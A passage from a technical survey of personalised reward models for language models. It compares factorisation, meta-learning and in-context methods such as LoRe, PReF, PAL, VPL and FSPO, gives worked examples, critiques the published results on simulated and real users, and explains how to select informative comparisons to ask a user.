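Suppose the two base functions are brevity and formality, and a new user has answered three questions. The table gives the first response's scores minus the second's.

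| Question | Difference in brevity | Difference in formality | Prefers the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | No |

Start with weights of (0, 0), which predict 50% for every question. To improve them, take each answer as 1 for yes or 0 for no, subtract the predicted chance, and multiply the score differences by the result. The sum over the three questions is

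0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.5, −1) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.75, −1.0).

With a step size of 1, these are the new weights. The user seems to dislike formality somewhat more than they like brevity. If the first response in a new pair is one unit briefer but one unit more formal, the difference in reward is 0.75 − 1.0 = −0.25, and the predicted chance that the user prefers the first response is 1 / (1 + e^0.25), or 0.44. The step also raises the joint probability of the user's three answers from 12.5% to 40%.

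A second step gives weights of about (1.17, −1.47). Further steps keep moving them away from zero without settling, because weights of (1, −1) agree with all three answers, and scaling them up always makes those answers more probable. The model would end up predicting the user's choices with near certainty from only three answers. A penalty equal to half the sum of the squared weights prevents this. The weights then settle at about (0.52, −0.64), and the predicted chance for the new pair is 0.47.

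The value that the penalty pulls the weights towards also matters. PReF pulls them towards zero, so all responses score the same for a user who has given no answers. *Personalize at Test Time* splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, and penalises only the deviation. A new user therefore starts at the average, and their weights move away from it as their answers justify. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest using the average of the training users for someone who has not answered yet. The average is the better default when a user has given very few answers, because the result stays close to a global reward model.

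LoRe also keeps the weights from growing by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one. In the example, the best weights that meet this requirement are (1, 0), which predict a 73% chance that the user prefers the briefer, more formal response. The requirement wrongly moves the prediction above 50% because non-negative weights cannot express the user's dislike of formality.

### Points, distances and distributions

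PAL builds on the ideal points described earlier. In its first version, a shared network places every response in a space, and the reward falls with the squared distance between the response and the user's ideal point. That ideal is a weighted average of J prototype points. If two prototypes represent lengths of 50 and 250 words, a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 100 words. That user would prefer a 120-word response to a 60-word one, because the first is 20 words from the ideal and the second is 40.

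The second version of PAL replaces the distance with a direction. It learns J prototype directions that depend on the prompt, mixes them using the user's weights, and rewards responses that lie in the resulting direction. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the factorised reward. This matters because PAL's best results on text came from the second version.

These methods all assign each user a single list of weights, no matter how many questions the user has answered. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) replaces that list with a probability distribution. A shared neural network, the encoder, turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve over possible tastes, centred on its estimate and wider when the estimate is less certain. The method then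 combines the curves, giving more weight to the narrower ones. If one comparison puts the taste at 2 with a variance of 1, and another puts it at 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.6 with a variance of 0.8.

Each base function has its own bell curve in the same space. A function gets more weight for a user when its curve is closer to the user's curve in centre and width. The weights are again positive and sum to one, so this method, like LoRe, has difficulty with dislikes.

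Variational reward factorisation also makes more cautious predictions when the base functions disagree. Suppose a user has equal weights on two functions, which give the difference in reward between two responses as 3 and −1. The average is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the user prefers the first response, but the method lowers this to 65%. However, it makes the same reduction whether the weights are equal because the user's many answers show an even mix of two tastes or because there is little data on the user.

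| Method | What users share | What is individual | Fitting a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Base functions on frozen embeddings, optionally with adapters | Non-negative weights that sum to one | Gradient steps on the weights |
| PReF | Base functions that start from a singular value decomposition | Weights of either sign, with a penalty on size | Penalised logistic regression |
| PAL | A map of responses, with prototype points or directions | Non-negative weights that sum to one | Gradient steps on the weights |
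| Variational reward factorisation | Base functions, their bell curves and an encoder | A distribution over tastes, which determines the weights | One pass through the encoder |

The encoder is fast because it needs no gradient steps. Lee and colleagues found that it computes a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PReF and PAL. For a million users, that is 10 minutes against about 30 hours for the slowest method. But even 30 hours is little compared with the 167,000 hours those users would spend making 20 comparisons each, so any advantage of the variational method has to come from better predictions.

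### Results with simulated users

Most of the large gains in this literature come from simulated users, whose tastes often have the form the method assumes. Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score eight responses to each prompt. They made each simulated user a weighted average of those models. They trained LoRe on 1,000 users with 45 comparisons each, then fitted it to another 1,000 users with nine comparisons each. When most users followed a single reward model, LoRe predicted 93.3% of the new users' choices, compared with 86.4% for a global reward model. When users were more alike, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%.

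This was a favourable test for LoRe. The simulated users had non-negative weights that summed to one, as LoRe assumes. Each comparison paired a user's favourite of the eight responses with their least favourite, whereas real users usually choose between responses that are closer in appeal.

PAL's main test on text used a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries known as TL;DR. Chen and colleagues took the comparisons of 31 real annotators but replaced their choices, so that 70% of them always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one. The figure of 91.6% for new users after ten answers each comes from the version with prompt-dependent directions, and required training the underlying language model of about 350 million parameters as well. Other versions did much worse after ten answers:

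| Version of PAL | Language model frozen | Language model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to an ideal point | 50.1% | 73.4% |
| Prompt-dependent directions | 74.7% | 91.6% |

A rule that always picked the longer summary would be right for 70% of these users without any answers from them. Only one version of PAL clearly beats this rule. Giving that version 100 answers per user instead of ten raised its accuracy only to about 92%. Chen and colleagues also report a gain of 36 percentage points over the best earlier method for new users, but that method treated all new users alike.

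The shared stage can require little computation. In the experiment, training took about an hour on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The smaller versions train only a two-layer network of 1.6 to 2.4 million parameters on top of the frozen language model.

Shenfeld and colleagues built their own simulation from seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour. GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two preferences, for example for concise and humorous responses. After 20 answers from a new user, PReF scored 85%, compared with 61% for PAL and 80% for VPL, which uses an encoder to infer a vector for each user. After only five answers, VPL scored 78% and PReF 77%. The results table labels these figures as win rates over unpersonalised responses, but the text describes them as a measure of how well the reward model ranks responses.

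The PReF paper also gives two estimates of how much data the method saves over a separate reward model for each user. The results section reports 25 times less data, and the opening figure reports up to 30 times fewer answers. A separate model needs 500 answers, so these ratios correspond to roughly 20 and 17 answers with PReF.

On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with system prompts that participants had written to describe how a model should behave. Responses based on those prompts beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's won 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. But a language model judged the responses, and the training answers also came from language models simulating the participants. PReF may partly have learned how language models imitate people, which would help it in this test but not in real use.

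### Results with real annotators

Gains are smaller when the choices come from people. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the original TL;DR choices of 40 annotators. They used 20 annotators for training and treated the other 20 as new users, who supplied 50 comparisons each. They also tested LoRe on PRISM, with 643 training users and 643 new ones. The table gives accuracy for new users.

| Data | Answers per training user | Answers per new user | Global reward model | LoRe |
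|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR | 150 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 3.8 on average | 3.9 on average | 61.0% | 71.0% |

In the two TL;DR rows, adding 50 comparisons per training user improved the global reward model by 4.3 points and LoRe by 0.5, so the advantage of personalising fell from 6.2 points to 2.4. Some of the apparent gain from personalisation may therefore come from using scarce training data more efficiently. A developer could get much of that gain by collecting more pooled data, without asking each new user for 50 answers.

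The PRISM result is much harder to explain. LoRe gained ten points over the global model from about four answers per person, and four answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user. PAL and VPL, with the same answers, scored below the global model for new users. Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting fault in LoRe's published code, which is a further reason for caution. When Lee and colleagues retrained the methods on a smaller language model, LoRe scored slightly below the global model on new PRISM users.

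Lee and colleagues' own method did slightly better. It reached 61.6% for new PRISM users, compared with 60.2% for the global reward model, and led by two points on TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training user. The lead was larger only on PersonalLLM, which had the most varied simulated users, where the method reached 95.1% compared with 90.5%.

The stronger argument for a distribution over tastes is that it makes predicted probabilities more reliable. If a model predicts many choices with a probability of 70%, about 70% of those predictions should come true. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 8.4 percentage points for the global model and 2.7 for the variational one. The variational model also had the smaller gap on TL;DR with 100 comparisons per training user, but with 150 its gap was slightly larger, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6. Reliable probabilities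 help developers who want to fall back on a general response when the model's predictions for a user are uncertain.

### A study with volunteers

Predicting choices between existing responses is only a step towards writing better ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the whole process on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT with a background in science or engineering. For each of 30 prompts, the volunteers chose between two responses. PReF's selection method picked the first 15 comparisons, and the choices were used to estimate each volunteer's weights. The other 15 tested the personalisation by pairing a GPT-4o response with a personalised revision of it. The volunteers did not know that the two sets of comparisons had different purposes.

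The researchers personalised each response by having GPT-4o revise it many times in different styles, such as formal and concise, and selecting the revision with the highest reward under the volunteer's weights. The base functions came entirely from the simulated users with seven attributes. Volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

This is the most direct evidence that a few answers can lead to text that people prefer. Functions learned from simulated users also worked for real ones, which is encouraging, but the study was small and covered a narrow group. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, because the volunteers differed so much: some preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The number of participants is not entirely clear, since the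 appendix breaks down the results for 25 people rather than 28.

A bigger problem is that the study compared a personalised second draft, selected from a large pool, with a baseline that was a first draft. Volunteers might have preferred a livelier or more concise revision regardless of their individual weights. To separate the effect of personalising from the effect of revising, the study would have needed another group of responses, selected from the same pool for the average user or for a different volunteer.

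### What the training users have to provide

Shared training needs data that links several preferences to the same person, which many datasets lack. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares a new method with six personalised reward models, including LoRe, PReF and PAL, but on only one family of benchmarks, because in the others every prompt belonged to a different user, who had a history of writing but no recorded preferences.

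PReF also needs several people to judge the same pair of responses. If only one person has judged a pair, the singular value decomposition cannot distinguish an unexpected answer caused by that person's taste from one caused by something about the pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had to add simulated judgements to PRISM, and even 113,100 of them filled only about 3% of the table of users and pairs.

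Real judgements would have been affordable. At the PRISM rate of £9 an hour, the 113,100 judgements would cost about £8,500 if each took 30 seconds, or about £118,000 if each took the 419 seconds that annotators spent comparing long responses. LoRe can do without overlap between users because it learns from the text of the responses, so similar responses to different prompts link users indirectly. How well this works depends on the embeddings.

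Shenfeld and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of users and pairs in the data, and with the size of the network that computes the shared base functions. Larger networks had less of an advantage as the data grew, so a developer with many comparisons may be able to use a small network, which takes less computation.

The answers also have to reveal disagreement between users. Chen and colleagues point out that annotators for many preference datasets are told to follow a strict rubric, so their answers reflect the rubric more than their tastes. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, PAL matched or exceeded much larger reward models even when it used a single prototype, meaning no personalisation. The researchers then created artificial disagreement by tinting images and assigning half of the users a preference for red and the other half a preference for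 blue. With the strongest version of this change, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a global model.

Finally, the training users have to differ in enough ways. Suppose everyone who likes brief responses dislikes formal ones to the same degree, and everyone who likes formal responses dislikes brief ones to the same degree. All the weights are then multiples of (1, −1), so the rewards depend only on the brevity score minus the formality score. If training adds the same error to both scores, the errors cancel for every training user, and no number of comparisons from these users will reveal them. But for a new user who likes brief, formal responses, with weights of (1, 1), the errors add together.

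### How much diversity is enough

Kang's diversity condition rules out any such hidden error that could change some user's best response. The condition holds if the users' weights span all J directions, which the weights in the example above do not.

In each round, the learner in the theorem generates responses with a policy that favours those with high estimated reward for the user, observes which one the user picks, and refits the shared functions and all the weights. Kang measures its loss as the gap in reward between the user's true best response and the one the learner ranks first. The total loss over all rounds stays bounded if the diversity condition holds. If the condition fails, the total grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, for every learner that keeps its response probabilities within a fixed ratio of the original model's.

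Kang gives a corresponding result for learning from a fixed dataset, where the number of comparisons needed for an expected loss of ε grows with log(1/ε). Each tenfold reduction in the loss requires the same number of additional comparisons. Under the bounds in the previous section, a tenfold reduction in error required a hundred times as many answers.

These fast rates depend on strong assumptions:

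- The set of users is finite and fixed.
- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two responses, and rewards are bounded.
- The true shared functions and weights belong to the class of models that the learner searches, and this class is compact, which roughly means that it is closed and bounded.
- The learner always finds the best fit to its data.
- Each user's best response beats the runner-up by at least some fixed amount.

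The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which near-ties in real use would violate. Once the estimated rewards are accurate to within half the assumed minimum gap between the best and second-best responses, the learner picks the right response every time and loses nothing more.

Kang describes diversity as necessary and sufficient for both rates, but the proofs don't fully support this. The theorem for fixed datasets assumes only the compact class and the gap, not diversity. For the online result, the same two assumptions may already guarantee diversity. If every best response leads by a fixed amount, an error that barely changes any user's reward cannot change any user's best response. Diversity would then never fail under these assumptions. The safer reading is that diversity affects how many comparisons the learner needs before its loss stops growing, and that this number can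 become very large when users vary little in some direction.

Learning can take many comparisons even when the loss is bounded. In Kang's simulation of ten users with ten base functions, the total loss had levelled off by 200,000 rounds, or 20,000 comparisons per user. The theorem covers a fixed set of people, so it offers no guarantee for a new user. It does support a practical check on the training data, which is to fit the weights and examine how much they vary in each of the J directions. If they hardly vary in one direction, the developer should recruit different users or reduce J, because more comparisons from the same people will add little.

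### Users whom the shared functions do not fit

Even if training goes well, some new users will have tastes that no mix of the base functions can represent. The volunteers who were indifferent to PReF's responses may be an example. Shenfeld and colleagues suspect that the seven attributes they used did not include anything those volunteers cared about. For PAL, Chen and colleagues suggest continually learning new prototypes as users arrive whose tastes the existing ones cannot represent.

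Asking such a user more questions does not help, and fitting the answers can do harm. If a user cares only about whether a response gives sources, and the responses with sources happened to be long, the fit will assign a large weight to length. The developer can detect this by holding back a few of the user's answers and testing whether the personalised reward model predicts them better than the global one, although so few answers will reveal only large differences. If the personalised model does no better, the global model is the safer choice for that user. When the same failure affects many users, their answers are well suited to learning another base function, but this requires retraining φ and refitting everyone's weights.

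## Training a model to infer preferences from a few examples

Reward factorisation uses shared training to learn what to measure, but it still fits each new user's weights with an ordinary regression. Another approach is to train a network to do this step too, taking a user's comparisons as input and predicting the user's other choices. Shared training then takes more computation, but fitting a new user takes only one pass through the network or a few gradient steps, and the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum.

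Most of these methods use meta-learning, which means training a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Here each task is to predict one user's choices. The training program picks a user, gives the model some of that user's comparisons, and adjusts the model to predict the others. Over many users, the model learns which choices tend to go together. For example, if people who choose bullet points usually choose short responses too, then after a new user chooses bullet points once, the model predicts a higher chance that they will like short responses.

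### Turning comparisons into a vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which compresses a user's answers into a short list of numbers, the user vector. A language model embeds the responses, and a small network combines the two embeddings in each comparison. An attention layer, which takes weighted averages of its inputs, then merges the comparisons into a bell curve over possible user vectors. Another network scores a new response from its embedding and a vector drawn from this curve. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the user's other choices, while a penalty keeps each curve close to a standard one unless the answers justify moving it.

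Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several attributes. Each simulated user cared about one attribute and answered two to eight questions. With two types of user, a version of VPL based on GPT-2, a small language model, correctly predicted 74.7% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a global reward model. With four types, VPL predicted 61.5% and the global model 53.5%.

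The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed. When two equally common types of user disagree on every remaining pair, a single model for all users cannot exceed 50% accuracy, so the baseline was bound to fail. Telling two types apart also takes only one bit of information. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder can recognise a few known types, which is much easier than placing a person among many slightly different tastes.

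When Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the answers at random, having more answers helped VPL, as expected from simple counting. If two types of user disagree on every question and a quarter of the answers are wrong, one answer identifies the type 75% of the time, a majority of three 84%, and a majority of seven 93%. When half of the answers were wrong, they contained no information, and VPL did no better than the global model.

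VPL can also give different users rewards on very different scales, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If one policy is trained on everyone's rewards, the users with the largest rewards dominate its training. Poddar and colleagues replaced each option's reward with that option's average probability of being preferred to the others, which lies between 0 and 1. This improved the policies in simulated robot tasks.

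*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small, separate transformer (the type of network behind language models) that reads all of the examples whenever it makes a prediction, instead of using a single user vector. Each example combines the embedding of a question and answer with a preference score, and takes up one position in the transformer's input, whereas the same example as text could take hundreds of tokens. Training varies the number of examples at random, and their order doesn't affect the predictions.

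Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys of 22 demographic groups in the United States and of people in 14 countries. Given 15 or 20 examples from a new group, GPO predicted the distribution of the group's other answers. The strongest alternative was a language model fine-tuned to read the examples as text. GPO's average similarity score was 7.1% higher than that model's on the US survey and 8.4% higher on the international one, and the alternative took about 4.7 times as long to train.

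These examples are more informative than a single person's choices, because each one gives the share of a group that chose an answer. Zhao and colleagues also tested individual respondents, but only on multiple-choice questions. To personalise long responses, a developer would have to train GPO on preferences between them and then use its scores to select text or train a policy.

### Learning where to start

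*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which keeps the weighted mix of base functions but learns shared starting weights that can be adapted to a new user in one gradient step. In each training round, MRM takes this step using 10% of a user's comparisons. It then tests the adapted weights on the other 90% and uses the error to improve both the starting weights and the base functions.

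Suppose there is one base function, most users have a weight near 2 on it, and a new user compares two responses whose scores differ by 1. With a starting weight of 2, the model predicts an 88% chance that the user picks the higher-scoring response. If they do, a step of size 1 raises the weight to 2.12. If they pick the other response, the weight falls to 1.12, so a surprising answer changes the weight much more than an expected one. If the weight started at zero, either answer would move it by 0.5, and the model would have to relearn what most users have in common.

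MRM also gives more weight to users whose preferences the adapted model predicts badly. It ranks the users in a batch by error and reduces the weight of those with errors below a threshold. With Cai and colleagues' settings, a user whose error is 0.5 above the threshold gets about 2.7 times the weight of one whose error is 0.5 below it, and the larger error further increases that user's influence.

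The gains are small. The table shows the accuracy of all three methods for new users, using the same embeddings. Each new user supplied about three conversations on PRISM or 50 comparisons on TL;DR.

| Data | Global reward model | LoRe | MRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training user | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

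Cai and colleagues' best results, such as 65.2% on PRISM, come from a newer embedding model that most of the baselines did not use. MRM's advantage over LoRe on PRISM comes from meta-learning, since accuracy fell to 63.1% when the researchers trained each user's weights independently. But some of its advantage over the global model may come from better shared base functions. On PRISM, the single adaptation step had a learning rate of 0.001, which barely changes a user's reward unless the base functions produce very large scores. Comparing the adapted weights with the starting weights would show how much the user's own answers contribute.

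Of the methods in this section, MRM uses the fewest resources to run. It stores two weights per user and adds nothing to the prompt. However, it cannot represent any taste outside the span of its two base functions, and adding more functions did not noticeably improve its predictions.

### Putting the examples in the prompt

In-context learning needs no shared training beyond that of the language model. The developer stores only the text of the user's past comparisons and puts some of them in the prompt before the new request, with the preferred responses marked. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so these examples make a response like the preferred ones more likely.

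If a user has more comparisons than fit in the prompt, the system has to select some. Retrieval does this by embedding the new request and finding the past prompts closest to it. For a user with 200 stored comparisons who asks for a recipe, it might return five about cooking. This helps when a user's preferences depend on the situation, but five similar examples may not show a general preference that would be clear from the other 195.

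A model that has not been trained to infer preferences from examples often uses them poorly. In *P-GenRM*, an 8-billion-parameter model that judged responses from Chatbot Arena improved from 56.4% to 58.5% when its prompt included the user's past preferences, a difference within the margin of error. On PRISM it improved from 52.0% to 56.2%.

Few-shot preference optimisation trains a language model to use examples of a user's preferences in the prompt. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) put up to eight of a user's comparisons in the prompt and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to favour the response that the same user preferred on another question. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that needs no separate reward model. Given a new user's examples in the prompt, the model writes a personalised response directly.

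The main test used 1,500 simulated users, although the paper calls them real at one point. A language model judged the responses on behalf of each user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method beat the original model.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO, apparently without personal examples | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
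| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true description of the user | 90.9% |

The third row matters most because ordinary preference training seems to account for 22.4 of FSPO's 32.6 points above an even split. Ordinary preference training also beat both VPL and the use of examples without training. FSPO's win rate rose with the number of examples, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. In this test, a user had to give more than four examples before personalising did better than ordinary preference training.

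A model that first writes a description of the user performs almost as well as one given the true description. During training, Singh and colleagues rewarded descriptions that were close to the text used to create the simulated user. The judge read that same text when it scored the responses, so the result partly measures how well the model recovers a hidden document, and real people have no such document unless they write one.

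P-GenRM also writes out what it infers, but it scores responses instead of generating them. From three past comparisons, it writes a profile of the user and a list of weighted criteria for the current request, then scores each response against them. For one PRISM participant who wanted music recommendations, it gave helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100 and factual accuracy 20. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it added a criterion for philosophical engagement, with a weight of 15.

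Its training begins with examples of such evaluations by OpenAI's o3 model, which it learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning then gives one point for ranking the user's preferred response higher, and up to half a point for covering preferences the user has stated or another model has inferred. The last stage adds harder comparisons. After imitation alone, the model scored 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, below a global reward model's 67.2% and 63.3%. After the full training, it scored 72.7% and 65.3%.

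More computation at test time can raise accuracy further. P-GenRM can write 16 evaluations for the user and eight based on the preferences of similar users, then average the scores. This increased accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. On eight graphics processors, the whole Chatbot Arena test took about 23 minutes instead of 14. The increase was modest because much of the time is spent processing the long prompt, and the parallel evaluations can share that work. Using 16 similar users instead of eight reduced accuracy to 72.6%.

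Generating even one written evaluation takes far more computation than producing a score with an ordinary reward model. That may be acceptable when a system chooses between a few finished responses, but not when it has to score every possible next token.

| Method | What shared training changes | Examples per new user in the main tests | Cost after shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Encoder, reward network and adapter | 2 to 8 | One encoder pass per user, then a reward score per response |
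| GPO | Small transformer on embeddings | 15 or 20 | Examples as a short list of embeddings for each prediction |
| MRM | Base functions and starting weights | About 3 conversations, or 50 comparisons | One gradient step per user, then a reward score per response |
| In-context learning | Nothing | A few | Examples in every prompt, plus any retrieval |
| FSPO | The language model | 4 or 8 | Examples in every prompt, and sometimes a written description |
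| P-GenRM | A language model that writes evaluations | 3 | Examples in every prompt and one or more written evaluations |

### Why more answers may stop helping

Shenfeld and colleagues compared their factorisation method, PReF, with VPL and PAL on simulated users who each had two of the traits described earlier.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
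| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper calls these numbers win rates in one place and AUC, a measure of ranking, in another. Either way, VPL and PReF were level after five answers, and VPL did not improve between ten and 20. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that in-context learning has difficulty using many examples.

One possible cause is that Poddar and colleagues trained the encoder on at most eight examples at a time on UltraFeedback, so it was not trained to combine 20. GPO avoids this problem by varying the number of examples during training. VPL's penalty for moving away from the standard curve could also contribute, because it makes the encoder less likely to keep fine distinctions that a small set of answers rarely supports.

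Averaging is another possible cause. An attention layer computes weighted averages, which stay the same if every input is repeated four times. A user who chose the shorter response in 4 of 5 similar pairs may therefore get almost the same vector as one who did so in 16 of 20, although the second record is much stronger evidence. The average still becomes more precise with more answers, so this would slow the improvement rather than stop it. But unless the encoder also receives the number of answers, its estimates have to be equally cautious in both cases. PReF's regression adds up the evidence from each answer, so the data gradually outweighs the penalty. Lee and colleagues' variational method also accumulates evidence, because it combines bell curves into a narrower one.

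Other experiments suggest that the plateau is specific to this implementation. Cai and colleagues found that VPL and GPO kept improving as new users supplied more examples, and FSPO's largest gain came between four and eight examples. But P-GenRM levelled off after three, which may reflect the small number of examples or the difficulty of summarising them in writing. The comparison also favoured PReF, because a user with two separate traits is close to the weighted mix that PReF assumes. A fairer test would train the encoder on sets of up to 20 answers and include users whose preferences do not fit a weighted mix so well.

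Factorisation still has the advantage that enough informative answers will bring the regression close to the right weights, provided the user's taste can be written as a weighted sum of the base functions. A trained encoder has no such guarantee, so a developer has to measure how it performs with each number of answers that users might give.

### Training on simulated users

Meta-learning needs many users with several answers each, and few datasets provide them. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million preferences instead. At the PRISM rate of pay, a million comparisons by people, at 30 seconds each, would cost about £75,000. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens per judgement, at 20 pence per million tokens, could judge each of the million pairs twice for about £400. Both figures exclude the cost of generating the responses, which is the same whoever judges them.

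Singh and colleagues had a language model write 30 personas for each combination of age, gender and location. Other models answered questions from several points of view. For example, answers about learning to cook might suggest watching videos, buying a recipe book or taking a class. A language model then chose between pairs of responses as each persona would. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order changed its choice.

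The first personas were too vague to determine many choices. When a description did not settle a comparison, the model picked a response at random and added a detail to the description that would justify that choice in future. This reduced the average uncertainty of a persona's choices from 0.64 nats, which corresponds to making the same choice about 66% of the time, to 0.13 nats, which corresponds to about 97%.

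Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, and this matters more for an inference network than for factorisation. Suppose there are two equally likely types of user, who would choose opposite answers. If people follow their type 97% of the time, one answer gives odds of about 32 to 1, and two matching answers give more than 1,000 to 1. If they follow it 75% of the time, the odds are only 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. A network trained on the more consistent users will be far too confident about the less consistent ones. In factorisation, base functions learned from simulated users can also be wrong, but a regression still sets each new user's weights, and the developer can tune its penalty on real people. An inference network learns from the simulation both what people may want and how reliable their answers are. Flipping some answers at random during training would make it more cautious with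 little extra computation.

The simulated users can also be too similar. Singh and colleagues regenerated data when the personas disagreed too much, because some overlap between users helps the model transfer what it learns. They also left out preferences about values and focused on recommendations, such as those for travel. A model trained this way may fail for people who combine tastes in unusual ways or who care about issues on which the personas never disagreed.

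Singh and colleagues tested the model on 50 people recruited online, who first answered comparisons and then judged responses to new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's response to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and preferred it to the response of a model fine-tuned on the varied responses 72.3% of the time. The study left out the model with ordinary preference training, which had won 72.4% of comparisons with simulated users. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the 68.2% came from the participants' own answers.

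### When to prefer this route

The strongest reason to choose a trained inference model is that preferences depend on the situation in ways that a few base functions don't capture. Someone may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. A factorised model can represent this if one of its base functions varies with the prompt in the same way, but a model that takes the examples and the request together as input can infer the relevant criteria for each request. A trained inference model is worth trying if a factorised model keeps failing on particular kinds of request even when users have given many answers.

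Informative text in the examples also helps. A user who asks about retirement reveals something about their age, whichever response they choose. MRM and PReF use the text only to score the two responses, while FSPO and P-GenRM can use everything in the prompt.

The training population matters as much as the new user's data. GPO became more accurate when Zhao and colleagues trained it on more groups. A developer with thousands of real users who have each answered several questions is well placed to train such a model. With only a few dozen users, the network may memorise them, so a regression with a handful of weights is safer. The regression is also better when users will give 20 or more answers, at least until someone shows that an encoder keeps improving with that many.

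Finally, the model has to beat a well-trained global model at predicting real people's preferences, and the early encoders have not done this reliably. In Cai and colleagues' tests on PRISM, VPL and GPO matched the global model for new users. In *P-GenRM*'s tests, they scored five to six points below it on PRISM and about nine points below it on Chatbot Arena, although the global model had trained on a broader, unfiltered set of comparisons. P-GenRM beat a global model of the same size on both datasets, but it had to generate a written evaluation for every score.

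## Choosing what to ask the user

Some comparisons reveal far more about a user's preferences than others, so the choice of comparisons affects the result whether a developer fits user weights or trains a network to infer preferences. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, adapted a language model to nine experts who scored business proposals. They gave the model one scored proposal as its only example, and repeated this with ten different proposals. On average, the most useful example raised the model's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points and the least useful by 2.5. The gain from the same example also varied widely between experts, so the usefulness of a question may depend on who is asked.

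### What makes an answer informative

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the weight on a base function is

p(1 − p) × d²

Here p is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first response, and d is the difference between the two responses' scores on that function. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information. The variance of the estimated weight is roughly one divided by the total information from the answers.

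The first factor peaks at 0.25, when the model gives each response an even chance of being chosen. It falls to about 0.05 when the model is 95% sure, so about five such answers provide as much information as one at even odds. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, recommends questions whose predicted answer is close to 50%. But two nearly identical responses also have a predicted chance of 50%, and a choice between them reveals almost nothing because d is close to zero. A useful comparison is between two responses that clearly differ in some way the developer doesn't yet know the user's preference about.

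How much a question helps also depends on the user's earlier answers. A tenth question about brevity can carry as much information as the first, but its answer removes less of the remaining uncertainty because the developer already knows the weight on brevity fairly well.

### The selection rule in PReF

PReF's rule applies this reasoning to all the weights at once. Let d now be the list of J score differences between two responses, and let ŵ be the current estimate of the user's weights. The estimate minimises the negative log-likelihood of the user's answers plus a penalty of c/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The second derivatives of this function form a J by J matrix called the Hessian:

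H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + cI

The sum runs over the questions already answered, dᵢdᵢᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the entries of dᵢ, and I is the identity matrix. H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from ŵ. Each answer makes the fit worsen faster in the direction in which the two responses differed.

The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around ŵ, given by (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ r². For a new pair with difference d, the model predicts a reward difference of ŵ · d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest error in this prediction for any weights in the ellipsoid is

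r × √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

Shenfeld and colleagues therefore ask the user about the pair with the largest √(dᵀH⁻¹d), which is the norm of the difference d under the inverse Hessian H⁻¹. The radius r grows exponentially with J in their proof, but it is the same for every pair, so it does not affect the choice.

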